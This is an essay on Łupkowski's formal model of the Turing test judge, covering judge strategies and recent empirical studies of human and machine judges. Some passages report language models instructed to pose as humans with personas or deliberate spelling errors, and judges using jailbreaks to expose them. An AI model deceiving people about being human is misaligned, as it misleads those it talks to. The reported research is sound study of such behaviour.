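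The other strategy uses necessary conditions, C₁ to Cₙ. Every human meets all of them, and anyone who meets all of them is human. The judge stops and says "machine" at the first failed condition, and says "human" only after all of them are met.

If A stands for "the player is human", the premises of the two strategies amount to these formulas:

- A ↔ (B₁ ∨ B₂ ∨ … ∨ Bₙ)
- A ↔ (C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ)

Both cases assume that the judge already has a complete criterion for telling humans from machines. The golden path theorem guarantees a correct verdict only if no machine can meet all the necessary conditions, because the second formula is false if one can. Łupkowski concedes that the truth of the premises is a very strong assumption and that the verdict depends heavily on the judge's knowledge and beliefs. He attributes this weakness to the unclear criteria for being human. He is right that these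 criteria are unclear, but a judge doesn't need a full account of being human, since a few questions that people and current machines answer differently would be enough.

The strategies also seem at odds with Łupkowski's second chapter, which argues that a judge is never justified in giving the verdict "human". In the model, a judge who reaches the end of a finite list "becomes sure", in the wording of the English version, that the player is human. The two claims are compatible if the judge is sure only relative to beliefs that may be false, but then the judge's certainty is only as reliable as those beliefs.

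Łupkowski wanted to find out whether the judge has an optimal strategy, but the model does little to answer this. Its rules allow the conditions in any order, although starting with the one that machines fail most often would save time. He used search scenarios partly because the next question should depend on the player's last answer, but in both strategies an answer only determines whether the judge continues or stops. The strategies are checklists, and a judge could follow them without any logic of questions. The logic would be more useful if different answers led to different follow-up questions, which search scenarios allow.

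### What judges ask themselves and what they ask the player

A judge who wants to know whether the player can play chess learns little by asking "Can you play chess?", since any machine can answer yes. Setting a chess problem is a better test. Łupkowski therefore distinguishes the questions judges ask themselves from the questions they put to the player. *Erotetic Search Scenarios* (Urbański and Łupkowski 2010) calls the first kind the interrogator's "hidden agenda".

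The simplest way to connect the two is to choose premises of the form "if the player is human, and the judge sets a certain condition and asks a certain question, then the player will give a certain answer." In Turing's chess example, the condition is the position on the board, the question asks for a move, and the expected answer is the rook move that gives mate. The judge asks the player the chess question and then asks himself whether the player gave the expected answer. The second question is easy to settle, but the premise is false, because many humans don't play chess.

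For more complicated conditions, Łupkowski uses a main scenario with smaller ones embedded in it. In the main scenario, the judge might ask himself whether the player can handle subcognitive questions, French's questions about unconscious human associations. The embedded scenario contains the questions for the player:

- Is "Flugly" a suitable stage name for a Hollywood star?
- Could one use "Flugly" as a teddy bear's name?
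- Can one use coconuts as musical instruments?
- Does freshly cut grass smell nice?

The premises of the embedded scenario specify which answers the judge will accept. Łupkowski suggests that Watt's protocol could be the basis for the main scenario, and even that a properly prepared protocol would be a kind of guarantee of correct identification. But Watt's survey gathered opinions about what indicates intelligence, and the premises could guarantee correct identification only if they correctly stated how humans and machines differ.

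Łupkowski's yes/no versions of French's rating questions lose most of the information in the ratings. A machine that rates "Flugly" far too high as a name for a teddy bear may still answer "yes", as most people would.

*A Formal Approach to Exploring the Interrogator's Perspective in the Turing Test* (Łupkowski, 2011) presents the same model in English. Its example is open-source software, whose source code must be publicly available and come with permission to modify it. Łupkowski spells out the link between the two kinds of question for necessary conditions in the book and for sufficient conditions in the article. Each premise in the article has the form "if the judge asks a certain question under a certain condition and the player gives the expected answer, then the player is human".

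This strategy would work very badly with yes/no questions. Suppose a judge treated the expected answer to any one of the four questions above as sufficient to declare the respondent human. A machine that answered at random would pass in fifteen cases out of sixteen. If all four expected answers were necessary, it would pass in only one case out of sixteen.

### Why the judge needs statistics

Necessary conditions cause the opposite problem, because real people sometimes fail them. Suppose, in an example that is not Łupkowski's, that a human meets each condition with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability of meeting all *n* conditions is then 0.95ⁿ, so 86 per cent of humans pass three conditions, but only 60 per cent pass ten, and the judge declares the other 40 per cent machines. Adding conditions to catch more machines therefore also misclassifies more people. In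 practice the results would not be fully independent. Someone who is tired or typing in a foreign language may fail several conditions at once, so the judge would misclassify fewer people than these figures suggest.

If the judge uses a more lenient rule and forgives one failure in ten, 91 per cent of humans pass. But the lenient rule also lets more machines through. A machine that meets each condition with probability 0.7 would pass the strict test 3 per cent of the time and the lenient one 15 per cent. The search scenarios don't help the judge decide whether it is worse to fail a human or to pass a machine.

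Łupkowski sees the need for such rules. He thinks a real judge would probably do best to combine both strategies and set an acceptable proportion of satisfactory to unsatisfactory answers. He suggests modelling the rules on French's Human Subcognitive Profile, a record of how a large sample of people answer subcognitive questions. He leaves the matter there because it is too specific for his general discussion.

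This omission is serious because Turing's test is statistical, as Łupkowski himself says in his first chapter. It also makes the strategies hard to combine. If a player meets a condition the judge considers sufficient but fails one the judge considers necessary, the premises imply that the player both is and isn't human, so at least one premise is false. With statistical rules, the judge could weigh one result against the other, but in a search scenario every premise counts as simply true.

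### The human player who loses by succeeding

The rule for winning works well when the player is a machine. But a human player would have to pass for a machine to win, even though the player is supposed to persuade the judge that the claim "I am human" is true. If the judge believes that claim, the judge has identified the player correctly and the player loses.

Human players in the Loebner contest had the opposite task. In Salon's *Machine Language* (1997), one of them recalls the sponsor's instruction: "Don't try to be a computer." Another describes having to persuade the judges of being human in Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?*

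The problem arises because the same rule is applied to two different roles. In Turing's three-person game, the man tried to mislead the interrogator and the woman tried to help. Łupkowski removed the second player but still allowed the remaining one to be human, and he gave that human the man's goal. The 2011 article avoids the problem by stating only when the interrogator wins or loses. The easiest fix is to let the player win whenever the verdict is "human". A human player and the judge can then both win, so the game is no longer one of pure conflict.

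### Two other formal models

Although Sato and Ikegami's machine judge surprised Łupkowski, a program could easily be the judge in his own model. Once someone has written down the conditions, the questions and the expected answers, the judge only has to compare each reply with the list and stop at the right place. The judge uses human knowledge to choose the premises, and the model has no procedure for choosing them.

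Stuart Shieber's papers of 2006 and 2007 are closer to what Łupkowski needs. Shieber modelled the test on interactive proofs, a theory from computer science in which a verifier questions a prover about a claim. The prover should almost always convince the verifier if the claim is true, and almost never if it is false. Repeating the questioning can make the probability of error as small as one likes. Łupkowski took the names "prover" and "verifier" from this theory, but he left out its error rates and its honest prover, who succeeds by convincing the verifier of the truth. The error rates would have given him a way to deal with humans who fail a condition, and the honest prover would have given him a sensible rule for the human player.

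## Reception, later work and evidence about judges, 2010 to 2026

No review of *Test Turinga* in a Polish journal has come to light. Łupkowski himself wrote or co-wrote two later articles that cite the book. *Turinga propozycja testu dla „papierowej maszyny szachowej” z 1948 roku* (Łupkowski, 2019) returns to the chess experiment that the book uses to justify a test with one player. Łupkowski now calls the experiment the prototype of the Turing test and probably its testing ground. Łupkowski and Jurowska (2019) cite the book on the importance of the judge in *The Minimum Intelligent Signal Test (MIST)*, which tries out one of the rival tests from the book's last chapter. Łupkowski's 2011 article presenting the model in English has eight citations, according to the journal that published it.

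Polish philosophers still write about the test. Krajewski (2024), in *Nie jestem przygotowany na… AI* ("I Am Unprepared for… AI"), describes how he used to set written exams at the University of Warsaw and let students use notes, phones and computers. Once programs could write an essay good enough to pass, he switched to oral exams, because a short conversation showed him how much a student understood. This is what Turing meant by a viva voce. For machines, Krajewski proposes a much harder test as a thought experiment, in which a robot would have to bring up a child from infancy into a reasonably normal adult. Łupkowski dismissed Harnad's robot test because nobody could say what it included, whereas Krajewski's at least has a result that one could check after about twenty years.

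### A machine as judge

Most of the tests in Łupkowski's fourth chapter replace the human judge with someone or something else. In 1996 Stuart Watt, who later wrote the draft protocol for judges, proposed an inverted Turing test in which a machine does the judging. He wanted to test "naive psychology", the natural human tendency to see minds in others and in oneself. The machine passes if, over many sessions, it attributes minds as human judges do and makes the same mistakes.

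Robert French replied that a mindless program could pass. It could do as well as a human judge just by asking subcognitive questions and comparing the replies with his Human Subcognitive Profile.

French's program closely resembles the judge in Łupkowski's model. If French is right, a judge could follow the book's strategy successfully without understanding people or machines. That wouldn't matter to someone who only wants a correct verdict, but it would undermine Watt's plan to learn about the judge's mind from the verdicts.

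In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Hager, Rathi and colleagues ran a version of Watt's test on 557 pairs of transcripts. In each pair, a human had questioned another human in one conversation and a machine in the other, and the judge had to say which was which. Human judges were right 55 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 76 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, did best with 89 per cent. Hager and colleagues doubt that the test measures what Watt intended, because GPTZero got this result without any model of minds. French had used an imaginary program to raise the same doubt thirty years earlier.

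The machine judges had different weak points. GPTZero was right about ELIZA, the keyword program from the 1960s, only 59 per cent of the time, while Opus and GPT-5.5 identified it every time. But when the hidden machine was told to play a particular character, Opus's accuracy fell from 96 to 59 per cent, and that of human judges fell from 69 to 40 per cent. The best judges were newer than the machines they judged and may have been trained on those machines' output.

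Other machine judges have done worse than people. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models that judged spoken dialogues averaged 45 per cent accuracy, against 73 per cent for humans. Several models labelled most dialogues human, while one tended to label them machine. Human evaluators also did better than AI examiners in the group discussions of *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), judging correctly 72 per cent of the time.

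The judges in Hager's benchmark read finished conversations and never chose a question, so none of this shows how well a machine would question a player. Choosing questions is the part of the judge's job Łupkowski cares about most.

Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed the Lovelace test, in which the machine's designer is the judge. The machine passes if it can repeatably produce something that the designer can't explain and that isn't the result of an error.

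### Scoring answers without a judge

Chris McKinstry wanted to do without a judge's impressions. He complained that the Turing test gives an all-or-nothing result, which doesn't help someone trying to build an intelligent machine step by step. His Minimum Intelligent Signal Test of 1997 uses only yes/no items, about half of which people should answer "yes". The tester collects answers from many people, puts the items to the machine in random order, and counts how often its answers match theirs. Guessing gives about 50 per cent, so only a much higher score is interesting. The machine can't dodge a question, and a computer can do the scoring.

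This makes the test easy to run but exposes it to the objection about stored replies. A complete tree of conversations is too large to build, but a list of yes/no questions with their usual answers can be built. McKinstry collected such a list from internet users between 2000 and 2005, and a program with a copy of it would score almost perfectly. The obvious remedy would be to use new, unpublished questions.

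Łupkowski and Jurowska examined two of McKinstry's assumptions, that the items are hard for machines and that the results are easy to evaluate. They argued against the first by citing Turney's success with French's subcognitive questions and IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

For the second assumption, they ran an online study with 50 questions from McKinstry's project, such as "Are most cats furry?" and "Is Napoleon dead?" One group of 137 people answered the questions, and another group of 126 acted as judges. The judges saw each question with the answer stored in the project, were told that a computer program had given the answer, and rated their agreement with it from 1 to 5. No program took the test, so the study has no machine scores.

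Łupkowski and Jurowska measured agreement within each group with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often two people give the same response (P) with how often they would do so by chance (Pₑ):

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

The agreement measure is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The people who answered the questions scored 0.79. Half of the project's answers are "yes" and half are "no", so two people gave the same answer roughly nine times in ten. The judges scored only 0.05.

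The judges' comments suggest one reason. Some didn't know what SETI was, and others looked for a catch in very simple questions. One said that Napoleon was alive in history, and another that a roommate's cat was called Napoleon. Łupkowski and Jurowska conclude that people are more critical when they evaluate an answer than when they give one, and that judging these answers isn't easy.

The comments are better evidence for this than the kappa of 0.05. The judges had five options and the other group had two, and kappa in its usual form counts "1" and "2" as disagreement even though both express approval. Kappa can also be very low when nearly everyone approves of nearly everything. If every judge chose 1 four times out of five and 2 otherwise, whatever the question, two judges would match 68 per cent of the time. Chance would produce the same rate of agreement, so kappa would be 0. Łupkowski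 and Jurowska don't report how the ratings were distributed, so one can't tell how much the judges disagreed.

The judges' task also differed from the one McKinstry described, because they said whether they agreed with an answer, not whether it was consistent with human intelligence. A judge could disagree with the answer "no" to "Do you need to get a license to have children?" and still think a human would give it.

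McKinstry's automatic scoring needs only the first group's answers, and those were consistent. Łupkowski and Jurowska accept that automation reduces the problem of biased judges but doesn't eliminate it, and they still call McKinstry's test one of the best alternatives to Turing's. The remaining bias comes from the choice of items and of the people whose answers set the standard. For example, a question about where Idaho is would be harder for people in Poland than for people in Oregon.

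### CAPTCHA

The judge in a CAPTCHA is also a program. Łupkowski considers the likeness to Watt's inverted test superficial, because the program's designers have built in the human knowledge it needs. The program also decides from a single task, while Turing's judge asks a series of questions.

The puzzle has to be easy for people and hard for programs, and its code and data should be public, so that its security depends on the difficulty of the problem. These demands conflict. Yahoo briefly used Gimpy, which showed seven distorted words and asked for three of them. Users found it too hard, so EZ-Gimpy, which showed a single word, replaced it. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik then wrote a program that solved 33 per cent of the Gimpy puzzles and 92 per cent of the EZ-Gimpy puzzles.

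The BaffleText CAPTCHA used distorted non-words like "ourses", and 33 people solved 79 per cent of 1,212 puzzles. A site that required a correct answer would therefore have rejected about a fifth of their attempts. Real people sometimes fail Łupkowski's necessary conditions too, and BaffleText had this problem with only one condition.

Łupkowski and Mariusz Urbański designed a CAPTCHA in which users pick the odd one out of three words. Łupkowski thinks a good CAPTCHA is useful whether or not anybody breaks it, because it either works as an automated Turing test or leads somebody to solve an open problem in artificial intelligence. But somebody could also break it with a shortcut, without solving the problem. He warns that a program could beat ESP-PIX, which asks what four pictures have in common, by using its public database of labelled pictures. He also cites attacks on text puzzles that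 needed only very simple image analysis. McKinstry's test and a judge with a fixed list of questions are also vulnerable to shortcuts.

### What real judges ask

Łupkowski's judge works out questions from beliefs about what humans are like. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen recorded what people do without such a plan. In a study they released in 2025 and published in 2026, 126 students and 158 people recruited online played Turing's three-person game. Each judge talked to a human and a machine on a split screen for five minutes, then tried to pick the human.

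Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of its games and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56 per cent. Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without this character, the figures fell to 36 and 38 per cent. Judges picked ELIZA in 23 per cent of its games and GPT-4o, also without a character, in 21 per cent. When GPT-4.5 played the character, judges were right 27 per cent of the time, far below the 70 per cent maximum that Turing predicted.

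Most judges made small talk and asked about the players' day, opinions and feelings. A judge learns little from such questions without some idea of which answers a machine would get wrong. The most accurate judges said something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a language model abandon its instructions.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, looked more closely at how judges reach their verdicts. In May 2026, 36 people in Finland questioned a human and ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, with no time limit. After each pair of answers, the judges said which one they thought was human and why. Segersven and Henttonen expected Finnish to give the model trouble, but 17 of the final verdicts were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

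They grouped the 178 interim verdicts by the judge's main reason. To score each group, they took the number of right verdicts, subtracted the number of wrong ones, and divided by the group's total, including undecided verdicts. Guessing would give a score of 0.

| What the judge went by | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Memories, feelings, tastes and other signs of a self | 73 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar and typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
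| Known abilities and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Access to the physical world | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Half the judges began with language, which was the least reliable basis for a verdict. One asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves, then based the verdict on a missing comma and a colloquial word form like "gonna". Using knowledge of language models gave the best score, but with only 24 verdicts the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Looking for signs of a self worked better than judging by language, but judges who did so tended to end up less confident.

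These results support the book's claim that the verdict depends heavily on what the judge believes. In Łupkowski's terms, many Finnish judges treated colloquial writing as a sufficient condition for being human, which it was not. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) also found that features of the players' language predicted judges' choices between humans and GPT-4 or GPT-5. A search scenario would have made these judges more systematic, but with the same premises they would have made the same mistakes.

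Both experiments have limits. Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' final score did not differ significantly from zero, a standard that is easier to meet with fewer judges. With 36 judges, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so they may have had some ability to tell the model from a human. In Jones and Bergen's study, the models needed a character written by the researchers. Bergen concluded, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that models can appear human but are less able to work out what that takes. Segersven and Henttonen's study weakens this conclusion, because ChatGPT wrote its own instructions from the description given to the human participants, and the researchers added only a rule about the length of its answers.

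Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They followed Turing's instructions for the three-person game as closely as they could, and only one participant misidentified the language model. They consider it premature to claim that such models have passed. Their result is a good reason not to assume that all language models perform alike, but it doesn't invalidate the results for GPT-4.5, whose success depended on the instructions it was given.

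### Does it matter who asks the questions?

Łupkowski assumes that a judge gains by choosing each question based on the last answer. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, compared judges who could do this with people who only read the transcripts. They used Łupkowski's form of the test, with one judge and one player, in 616 games of up to five minutes. The live judges were right 64 per cent of the time. Fifty readers, who judged 50 transcripts each, were right 60 per cent of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o, given the transcripts to read, did worse than either group.

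This suggests that untrained judges gain little from being able to follow up their own suspicions, perhaps because they seldom do it well. It doesn't show that questioning is useless, since the readers benefited from questions somebody else had asked. Łupkowski's strategy might help untrained judges, but none of these experiments gave them a search scenario to follow or restricted them to yes/no questions.

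In the study's one-player test, live judges called 71 per cent of the humans human, but also 40 per cent of the machines. The gap between these figures measures how well they told the two apart. Readers called one version of GPT-4o human 84 per cent of the time, more often than they did real people. This version had instructions to write informally and make spelling mistakes, a trick Turing allowed in 1952.

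These data provide little evidence for or against Turing's rule excluding expert judges, which Łupkowski keeps. Rathi and colleagues found no significant link between readers' accuracy and their self-reported knowledge of language models, and Hager and colleagues report no consistent link in Jones and Bergen's games either. But people who describe themselves as knowledgeable may not be experts, and the Finnish judges did best when they used what they knew about such models.

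Shared background may matter more. The students in Jones and Bergen's study did slightly better than the people recruited online, possibly because they could ask each other about their campus. Questions about a particular campus would be hard to fit into Watt's protocol, so a judge who relied on it alone would lose this advantage.

Longer games have not so far made judges reliable at identifying language models. Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes per game. Judges still picked LLaMa as the human in 56 per cent of its games, as before, and GPT-5 in 59 per cent, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent. Łupkowski's argument from out-of-reach questions sets no limit on how long it might take to expose a machine, so a judge's failure to do so in fifteen minutes, or even fifteen hours, can't count against it.
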